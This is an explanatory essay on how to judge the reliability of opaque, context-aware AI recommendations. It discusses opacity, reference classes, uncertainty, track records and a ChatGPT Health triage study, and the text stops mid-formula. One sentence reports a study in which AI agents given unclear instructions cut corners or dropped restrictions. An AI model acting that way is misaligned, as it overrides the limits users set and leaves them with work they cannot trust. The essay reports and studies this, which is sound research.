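# Judging the reliability of context-aware recommendations from opaque AI systems

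## What makes an AI recommendation opaque and context-aware?

An AI recommendation is advice about what to do or choose that a computer system produces after learning from data, without a programmer writing a rule for each case. Online shops and streaming services have long used such systems to suggest purchases and films. More recently, people have begun asking chatbots open questions about their health, work and money. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the resulting advice is context-aware, meaning that the system adapts it to the particular case. Most of these systems are also opaque, meaning that the people who use or examine them cannot tell why they produced a given output. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that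 even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs.

Opacity and context-awareness both make it harder to judge a system's reliability, which is how often its advice is right over a stated class of cases. People ordinarily judge advice in part by following the adviser's reasoning, and opacity prevents this. They also look at how the same advice worked out for somebody else, but this is weaker evidence when the advice depends on context, because the other person's case may differ in a way that matters.

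### Secrecy, expertise and scale

People often call an opaque system a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) explains that we can see such a system's inputs and outputs, but not why the model turns one into the other. The paper also recounts three causes of opacity that Jenna Burrell listed in 2016 and that most later writers start from: corporate or state secrecy, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and the system's scale and complexity.

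Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder note that its documentation indicates a model simple enough to follow, but it remains a black box to anyone without access to the owner's proprietary material. OpenAI also withheld the size, training data and training method of its GPT-4 language model, citing competition and safety in a passage that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes.

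Opacity caused by a lack of expertise depends on the user as much as the system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, stress that a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to a user without the skills to examine it. A physician, for example, may be unable to read code that an engineer reads easily. But Wood and Rebera add that the engineer may also be unable to work out how the model operates, because it has too many connections to go through or because its developers replace it with a retrained version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

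Disclosure and education do not cure that last difficulty. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined it precisely for scientific simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that matter for knowing whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most computational science was opaque in this stronger sense, since no human can examine and justify every step.

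### Fully visible and still unexplained

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that researchers with such an open-weight model have full access to its internal states and to the probability of every possible output. *Instella* (2025) reports that most open-weight models come without their training data or the details of their training. Researchers can still see every number that produces the advice, but this does not explain the advice.

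A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2, and a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns it into 0. Training starts from largely random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on its training data. Anyone can check one neuron by hand, but a model with ten billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs roughly ten billion multiplications for each word or fragment of a word, which would take a person more than 300 years at one per second without breaks.

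Someone who spent the 300 years checking the arithmetic would know that it was right, but would probably still have no idea why the model had recommended one painkiller over another. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a similar objection to Humphreys's definition. A person can know every step of a computation if we divide it into a few large ones, but if we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems better for advice, because patients and doctors want to know which facts about the case made the difference and have little interest in the multiplications.

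In a program that people write by hand, an auditor can find the rule behind a recommendation, such as a line in a medication checker that withholds a drug from anyone with a certain condition. Nobody writes such a line into a neural network, and its equivalent may be spread across many neurons. Individual neurons can also be hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of efforts to work out what happens within models, explains that many neurons respond strongly to several ideas that seem unrelated to people, rather than to a single idea such as blue. The survey uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. Researchers have closed this gap in places, but most of their detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, according to *Mechanistic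 Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

Watching a model learn does not remove the opacity either, because designers with complete access to the training process may still not understand it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes not knowing which patterns a trained network encodes from not knowing how training produced them. Training is hard to understand because small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the path depends on the training data.

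Researchers disagree about whether any of this opacity is permanent. Stein and Raidl think some of its sources may be irreducible, since removing them would change how these systems learn. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the observer's limitations, which would mean that a more capable observer would not be enough to remove it. Barez and colleagues see open challenges but no fundamental barrier. The answer matters a good deal for research but very little for someone who has to decide now whether to follow a chatbot's advice.

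### Advice that depends on the case

Context-aware recommendation is older than chatbots. Engineers first built it into recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, books or restaurants. A conventional recommender estimates ratings. Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, write its task as a function:

R: Users × Items → Ratings

One can picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, because nobody has rated everything, and the system estimates what belongs in them. The table has no place for circumstances. A parent's choice of books for the children may be of no use in predicting what the same person wants to read for work, and a system that lumps the purchases together will do worse at both. The context-aware version adds what is missing:

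R: Users × Items × Contexts → Ratings

Context here means factors such as the time, place or purpose of a purchase. De Pauw and Goethals (2025) report in *Weighted Tensor Decompositions for Context-aware Collaborative Filtering* that a popular way to build a context-aware system is to treat each factor as an extra dimension of the ratings table. A film service, for example, might have one layer of ratings for weekdays and another for weekends.

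In the most common design, the designers choose a list of factors beforehand, and Adomavicius and colleagues admit that this is hard. For example, it may be unclear whether a diner's clothes matter to the choice of restaurant. The list helps anyone judging the advice, because a factor missing from it cannot enter the calculation in its own right. A language model has no such list. The user describes the situation in ordinary sentences, and any word may alter the output, including words the user took for background.

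A woman with a sore back might ask a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a few days. For most healthy adults the answer is yes. If she then adds that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, the answer should change to no, at least until she has spoken to a doctor or pharmacist, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, the business researchers Vardi and Sedoc (2026) call this narrowing a refinement, because the new case lies inside the old one. Advice that suited the broad description may fail in the narrower case.

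Now suppose that she leaves out the warfarin and adds that her back is "absolutely killing" her after a weekend of moving her sister's ridiculous piano. The colourful wording is irrelevant to whether the drug is safe for her, and a system that changed its answer because of it would be making a mistake. (The lifting itself might be relevant to a different question, such as what is wrong with her back.)

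Language models make mistakes of this sort. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) altered the patient's gender or the style of writing in clinical cases, and found that models' treatment recommendations shifted measurably while those of human annotators stayed mostly the same. Newer models may be steadier, and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) continues this research by comparing five language models with clinicians on cases with the gender removed or the tone made more colourful. Gender is difficult to use as a test because it is irrelevant to some complaints and important to others. A doctor who hears of abdominal pain, for example, has good reason to ask whether the patient could be pregnant. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the rest of the case, so a fixed list of facts to ignore would not solve the problem.

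### Three questions about one piece of advice

Three questions about the woman's chatbot are easy to confuse: whether it is usually right, whether it is right about her, and whether she can tell.

A chatbot that answers 95 out of 100 questions about painkillers correctly is usually right, but it may still be wrong about a particular user's question. It can also be right about her case by luck. If it is right for good reasons that she can't recognise, she may sensibly ignore good advice. Some philosophers hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its results even if nobody understands how it works. On that view, knowing that the chatbot is usually right largely settles whether she may rely on it, though she would still have to know which cases its record covers.

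A user needs to know whether the system weighed the right details of her situation, but the output alone is not enough to establish this. Suppose a woman with a sore back, who takes no other medicines, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen and is told that it is fine. One chatbot might give this answer but reverse it if she mentioned warfarin, while another might give it to everyone with a sore back. Both would be right about her, possibly in identical words, so she could not tell from the answer which kind of chatbot she had consulted. Vardi and Sedoc find that users often lack a principled basis for deciding whether to rely on a specific recommendation, and that in many situations there is no ground truth, or independently established right answer, to check it against.

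### Uncertainty in the world, the model and the question

Even a system that weighs every stated fact properly will sometimes be uncertain, and the source of the uncertainty affects what can be done about it. Statisticians traditionally distinguish two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is, because the available information does not determine the outcome. For example, two people with the same sore back and medical history may respond differently to the same pill. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A system trained without any data on ibuprofen and warfarin would have epistemic uncertainty about taking them together, which more data could reduce.

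*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a standard way of separating the two:

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

In this equation, x is the case, y is the outcome and θ is one plausible setting of the model's learned numbers. H, the entropy, measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when the chances are even. E is an average over the plausible settings. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the last term, the epistemic part, is how much we would learn about the outcome if we knew the correct setting.

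Two equally plausible models predict whether a pill will help. If both give a 50% chance, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric because learning which model is correct would not reduce it. If one gives a 0% chance and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because learning which model is correct would show whether the pill will help.

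The definitions are less settled than the equation suggests. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), which argues for rethinking the whole scheme, gives the example of two remaining candidate models that flatly contradict each other. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models call it maximal here, while those who define it by the number of candidate models left call it almost nil. The equation is also a problem in practice, because a chatbot in use normally has a single set of learned numbers. If that set stands in for the whole range of plausible ones, the epistemic term is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that the equation then counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from something the model never learned.

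Neither kind of uncertainty quite fits the woman who takes warfarin and does not mention it. The chatbot may have learned everything known about the two drugs, and anyone with her full list of medicines may be able to predict her risk of bleeding quite well. The uncertainty comes from a fact she didn't supply, so it makes sense to call it missing-context uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues treat it as a form of "underspecification uncertainty", which also includes doubt about what task the user has in mind. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes it from gaps in the model's knowledge. Missing context is common even in plain factual questions. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out has not said in which country, and Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google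 queries contain ambiguities like this.

They point out that more training cannot remove this uncertainty, because it arises from what the user left out. If the chatbot asks what other medicines she takes, one short answer resolves it. She would not learn from a confidence figure such as "80% sure" that the remaining doubt depends on a fact she could supply in a sentence, even if such answers turn out right 80% of the time.

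But the chatbot can ask for a missing fact only if it detects that the fact is missing, and that ability is still weak. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents working on long tasks from incomplete instructions, concludes that current agents cannot reliably recognise when information is missing. When the instructions were unclear, agents in the study cut corners or dropped restrictions. The user may not notice the gap either, because people leave out facts they do not know are relevant. A woman who knew that warfarin mattered might not have needed to ask her question.

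## Is a good track record enough to trust a single recommendation?

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied reliabilism, the view that a reliable process justifies belief in its results, to computer simulations. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended this version, called computational reliabilism, to medical AI. Durán and Jongsma imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff may trust a dose without following the calculation, because the algorithm's results are trustworthy most of the time.

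A run of successes is not enough, because it may be luck. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether each of five patients has an infection may get all five right, but still has only an even chance of being right about the sixth. Durán and Formanek therefore look for evidence that the process behind the results is sound. Developers can check that a program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with measurements, and see whether models built in different ways agree. They can also consider how well the same methods have worked before and what experts know about the subject. Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as weak evidence by itself, since it can be idiosyncratic, and comparison with measurements as much stronger evidence.

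### Results without reasons

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't certain how lithium steadies mood. Some treatments with convincing explanations turned out to be mistakes. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. If an opaque system diagnoses more accurately than an understandable one, choosing the understandable one will leave more patients with the wrong diagnosis. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, note that some writers call the preference for understandable systems a potentially "lethal prejudice", and defend understandable systems against that charge.

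Hurricane forecasting is perhaps the clearest case of people relying on an opaque model because it has performed well. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

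This record is informative because forecasters learn within days where a storm went. They also ask the same few questions about every storm and can compare rival models on identical cases. Beisbart makes a similar argument about AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate, so it seems fair to believe the next prediction.

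Advice about painkillers is much harder to score. Most people who take ibuprofen with warfarin for a few days will not have a serious bleed, so a chatbot that wrongly approves the combination will usually appear to have been right.

### From a thousand cases to one

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) states the reliabilist inference that when people form beliefs from a model's outputs, their chance of being right equals the model's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations". The difficulty is deciding which situations are relevant.

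Suppose a chatbot has answered 1,000 questions about painkillers and got 950 right. Forty of the questions came from people who take blood thinners, and it got only 20 of those right, compared with 930 of the other 960 (about 97%). Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a woman who takes warfarin belongs to the group for which it is right half the time. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) similarly warn that when people make decisions with the help of AI, excellent overall performance can mask failures in subgroups.

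Evaluators can count people on blood thinners separately, but they have to think of doing so, and the number of possible groups doubles with each yes-or-no fact considered. Twenty such facts about a patient, such as whether she is pregnant, has kidney disease or once had a stomach ulcer, combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. Each combination is a context in which the right advice might be different.

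Testing even one context takes a lot of cases. If a system's true error rate in that context is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is:

(1 − p)^n

If a system's error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases first drops below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 cases without an error. Repeating that for every combination of the twenty facts would take more than 300 million cases.

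In practice nobody would test every combination, since many are very rare and most of the facts make no difference to most questions. An auditor of a hand-written program might find that it uses only three of the twenty facts. The auditor could then test the eight combinations of those three with about 2,400 cases, and ask a pharmacist whether the other seventeen facts should matter. An auditor can't narrow the tests this way for an opaque system, because nobody can see which facts its answers depend on.

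### Choosing the comparison group

Even with a very large track record, it is unclear which part applies to a particular person. Suppose a chatbot is right 97% of the time about back pain and 85% of the time about patients over 70. A 72-year-old with back pain belongs to both groups, and the record may include too few people like her to measure the chatbot's accuracy for them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this reference class problem in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. He wrote that one can place a person or event in many classes, and that different probabilities will result.

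Using a narrower group helps only up to a point, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) explain in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. An insurer that wants to know the chance that Alice will die within a year might look at women of her age with her blood pressure. But it could also take account of her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history, and each choice will generally give a different estimate. If the insurer uses everything it knows about Alice, the group will be too small to estimate anything from.

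In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the problem is not limited to treating probability as a frequency in a group, because the other main interpretations, such as degree of belief, have their own versions of it. The problem also has practical consequences. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews medical risk models and finds that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. It suggests that the patient may not have a single true risk.

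*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that this is "not actually a problem", because people can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the groups that interest them. That is sensible advice for an insurer or a hospital, which can name its groups in advance, but it is less useful to a patient, who wants the group that shares every relevant fact about her and may not know which facts those are. Statistical methods with formal guarantees have a related limitation, since they usually guarantee a success rate averaged over many cases, not one that holds in every context.

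### Equally good records, different advice

Two systems can have the same record and still give a particular person different answers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of models that differed only in small ways, such as the random numbers at the start of training. The models scored almost equally on ordinary tests, but their results diverged on tougher ones, such as eye scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many possible models the developers end up with. (It is a separate matter from users leaving facts out of their questions.)

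Two chatbots might both approve ibuprofen for a woman with a sore back, even though only one would change its answer if told she takes warfarin. A test that included nobody on warfarin could give them identical scores.

Roth and colleagues later showed that such disagreements can be used to improve the models. Their method first finds the people to whom model A gives a much higher probability than model B, or the reverse. Suppose there are 2,000 such patients, and their average risk of an illness is 30% according to A and 10% according to B. If 12% of them then fall ill, A is clearly wrong about the group, and lowering its estimates for these patients by 18 percentage points makes it more accurate. One can then compare the models again. Each round reduces the error of at least one model by a meaningful amount, so the process soon ends with two models that agree about almost everyone.

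But models that agree can still be wrong. Roth and colleagues point out that if it rains on a random half of all days, nobody can tell from a list of dates and outcomes whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or half of them were certain to be wet. They also discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the two models still differ. They don't say what Kasey's true probability is, but they can promise that few people are in this position, so it is practical for an institution to consult experts about them or give them the benefit of the doubt. Roth and Tolbert (2025) conclude in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for predictions about many people but cannot solve it for one. The method also needs numerical predictions and known outcomes, so it suits a hospital's risk scores better than a chatbot's advice.

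### Records that did not carry over

Sometimes a model earns a good record through shortcut learning, which means using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported excellent accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The images of infected and uninfected patients had often come from different sources, so a model could score well by recognising the source. These cues included the markers that show left and right on an X-ray and the way patients held their shoulders.

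In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies in detail and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

A good score can also mislead when the labels are flawed. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs. But Durán denies that this justifies calling anyone a criminal because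 of their face. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network could use only facial features.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, when outsiders tested it. The model was meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It scored 0.63 on the measure Wu and Zhang used, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. STAT (2022), in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported that Epic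 then revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

These models are all old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The cases are still good evidence about track records, because in each one the developers had impressive figures and an outsider could not have told from the figures alone that something was wrong.

### When the world or the model changes

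An accurate record can go out of date. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a system is used on differ from those in its training or tests. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a diagnostic system that has learned to associate a neighbourhood that has a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may start to overestimate how serious cancers there are. Patients might then have unnecessary operations, and the error would be hard to notice because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never finds out that it would have stayed harmless.

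Hospitals can cause a shift themselves by acting on a model's ratings. One well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received intensive care. If doctors had used its ratings to withhold that care, the ratings would have become dangerously wrong.

The system may also change. Véliz and colleagues observe that this weakens the comparison with aspirin, whose mechanism stays the same whether or not anyone understands it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) calls it "update opacity" when users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Developers have good reasons to update, such as correcting for distribution shift. But an update that makes a system more accurate overall may still make it worse for some patients, and a doctor who has learned when to overrule the old version may overrule the new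 one in the wrong cases.

If the developer does not announce the update, the doctor may not know there is a new version to learn about. A person who has consulted a chatbot under one name for a year may have built up a track record that mixes several different models. An evaluator who has tested a context with 300 cases would, strictly speaking, have to test it again after each update, unless they have some other reason to think the answers in that context have not changed.

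### A strong record in diagnosis

Recent results are too strong to ignore. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, of the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

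These figures can help a patient whose doctor disagrees with the system. Suppose that both rates for emergency cases apply to the same 100 cases. The system is right in 80 and the doctor in 47, so they must both be right in at least 27. If they are both right in 27, the system alone is right in 53 cases and the doctor alone in 20. So when only one of them is right, it is the system about 73% of the time, or more often if the overlap is larger. A patient who knows nothing else about the disagreement should follow the system's recommendation.

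But she or her doctor usually does know something else. The doctor may have examined her, or may know that she often forgets to mention one of her medicines. The study used simulated cases, where nobody has to get the facts from a frightened patient. An accuracy of 80% could also mean near-perfect results on common conditions and frequent failure on some unusual combination of illnesses, and a patient with that combination could not tell from the overall figure.

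### How much of this can a reliabilist accept?

Reliabilists can accept most of these points. Ferrario and colleagues say explicitly that their claims about reliability apply to a process, not to any single use of it. Durán holds that reliability is a system's propensity to give right results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record. Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, as with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

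On this view, the failures described above are reasons to collect better evidence. Ferrario and colleagues ask for tests at outside institutions, separate results for subgroups, monitoring once a system is in use, and notices to users when it changes. Outside tests and subgroup results are the kind of evidence that exposed the flaws in Epic's model and would reveal the chatbot's 20 mistakes about blood thinners. It would also be unfair to require a machine to be certain about each case when no doctor can be.

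This reply works well for a narrow tool. A system that looks for fractures in X-rays receives one kind of input and answers one question, so a hospital can say fairly precisely which cases its record covers. The reply is much less convincing for a chatbot. According to Ferrario and colleagues, someone is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. But the task of the woman's chatbot could be described as answering medical questions, answering questions about painkillers, or advising people on warfarin about ibuprofen. The chatbot may be reliable at the first two and unreliable at the third. If Hájek is right that propensities have their own reference class problem, talking about propensities instead of past frequencies does not tell her which description to use.

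Durán and Jongsma also acknowledge that trusting a prediction is different from taking advice. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups could claim to be putting safety first. A perfect record of predicting infections would not show which group is right. If the system recommends a treatment directly, that choice may already be built into the recommendation. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque recommendation for chemotherapy could contain judgements about pain and length of life that neither the patient nor the doctor can examine.

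In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that physicians should at least be able to assess whether a system's outputs are reasonable and understand the data that went into them. That seems right, but it means that the justification for trusting a recommendation comes partly from the physician's knowledge, not from the track record alone. A patient who consults a chatbot at home often lacks that knowledge.

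Doboszewski and Elder defend a more limited position that fits the evidence better. They argue that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Hurricane forecasters, for example, can check a model's forecast against other models before a storm arrives and against the storm's actual path afterwards. A chatbot's good record on similar cases is a reason to take a single answer seriously, and a stronger one when evaluators have checked that the chatbot responds properly to the details that make the case different.

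## Can testing from outside show how context changes the advice?

To find out whether a chatbot responds to a detail, an evaluator can ask the same question with and without it and compare the answers. This counterfactual test requires no knowledge of how the chatbot works. If a chatbot stops approving ibuprofen once a user mentions warfarin, the mention of warfarin probably changed the answer. One pair of answers is weak evidence, though, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

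Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale to study triage, the process of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and the researchers collected 960 responses from it between 9 and 11 January. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Another team then repeated part of the test on other models and found that the under-triage rate depended heavily on how the evaluators asked for an answer.

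### Sixteen versions of each patient

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios in two forms each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. This gave 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes. For each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within a few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians decided the right answers using clinical guidelines. They accepted only one letter for the 30 "clear" vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the 30 "edge" vignettes.

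The researchers then varied four details in each vignette. The patient was a man or a woman, and the message either identified the patient as Black or did not mention race, in which case the researchers counted the patient as white. The message could also mention an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport, and it could include a misleading remark from someone else, either false reassurance, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. Each detail had two settings, so each of the 60 vignettes had 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, for a total of 960.

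This is a factorial design, so every response provides evidence about all four details. Researchers can measure the effect of the remark by comparing the 480 responses with it to the 480 without it. Both groups contain the same vignettes and the same mix of race, gender and obstacles, so none of those can explain a difference. Researchers can then regroup the same responses by race or gender to measure those effects. The design can also show whether details interact, for example whether a remark matters more when the patient is a woman, although detecting interactions takes more data.

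The researchers gave the chatbot each version of a vignette only once. That let them measure average effects over many vignettes, but if two versions of one vignette got different answers, nobody could tell whether the changed detail was responsible or whether the chatbot would have varied its answer even with identical wording.

### An odds ratio of 11.7

One of the researchers' eight planned comparisons showed a statistically significant effect. In edge cases, the chatbot's answer differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with the remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without it (3.3%), so the remark made a change four times as likely. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, which is easy to misread as a nearly 12-fold increase in likelihood.

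The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. The odds of a changed answer were 32/208 (0.154) with the remark and 8/232 (0.034) without it, so the odds ratio is about 4.5.

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each vignette. Suppose a remark raises the chance of a changed answer from 50% to 90% in one vignette and from 10% to 50% in another. The odds rise ninefold in both. But if we pool the two vignettes, the average chance rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds rise only about 5.4-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the 11.7 runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the study is good evidence that the remark had an effect but doesn't measure the size of that effect precisely.

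The test shows that a friend's mistaken opinion can change the advice in borderline cases, but 30 of the 32 changed answers that followed a remark stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. Only 21 of all 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the study does not show that a friend's remark generally makes the chatbot recommend less urgent care. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly rarer with the remark (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

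### Details that made no measurable difference

The study found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but it doesn't rule out such effects. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that these data are compatible with an under-triage rate anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to about 14 points higher, and a 14-point difference would be a serious bias.

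One vignette shows how easily chance can produce an apparent racial difference. It described a man or woman with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, and included the test results. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in four of the eight versions that mentioned being Black and in one of the other eight. If five of the 16 versions were going to fail and race had no effect on which ones, a split at least this uneven would still happen 28% of the time. The researchers also used a stricter threshold for significance because they made eight comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸).

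Medical findings had a much larger effect than any of the four details. Accuracy in clear cases was 78% when the vignette included findings and 55% when it did not. In one vignette, a young man had a sore throat and a mild fever. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health correctly told him to stay at home in all 16 versions. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16, and the researchers counted these as errors because the right answer was still to stay at home. But someone who has not had a strep test arguably has a reason to get one, so the change in advice may have been a sensible response to missing context.

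The clearest failure was in a vignette about a patient with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions that gave only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts any safer, so this can be judged a fault without a reference answer. The researchers then tested seven scenarios and found no rule for when the banner appeared. In one scenario the pattern was reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 versions that included findings but only 7 of the 16 that did not. Tests like this can show that a detail matters in one case, but they do not explain why, so the effect in the next case is hard to predict.

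### Two illnesses behind the 52%

Only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies. They described two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without medical findings. Each vignette had 16 versions, which produced 64 responses in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, all recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged versions. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health's explanations often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. According to the study's supplement, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 asthma versions without findings and 13 of the 16 with them. For diabetic ketoacidosis, it under-triaged none of the versions without findings and five of those with them.

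A referee for the journal objected, in the published *Peer Review File*, that the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times if most of the variations made no difference to its answers. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a set of clustered responses is worth:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

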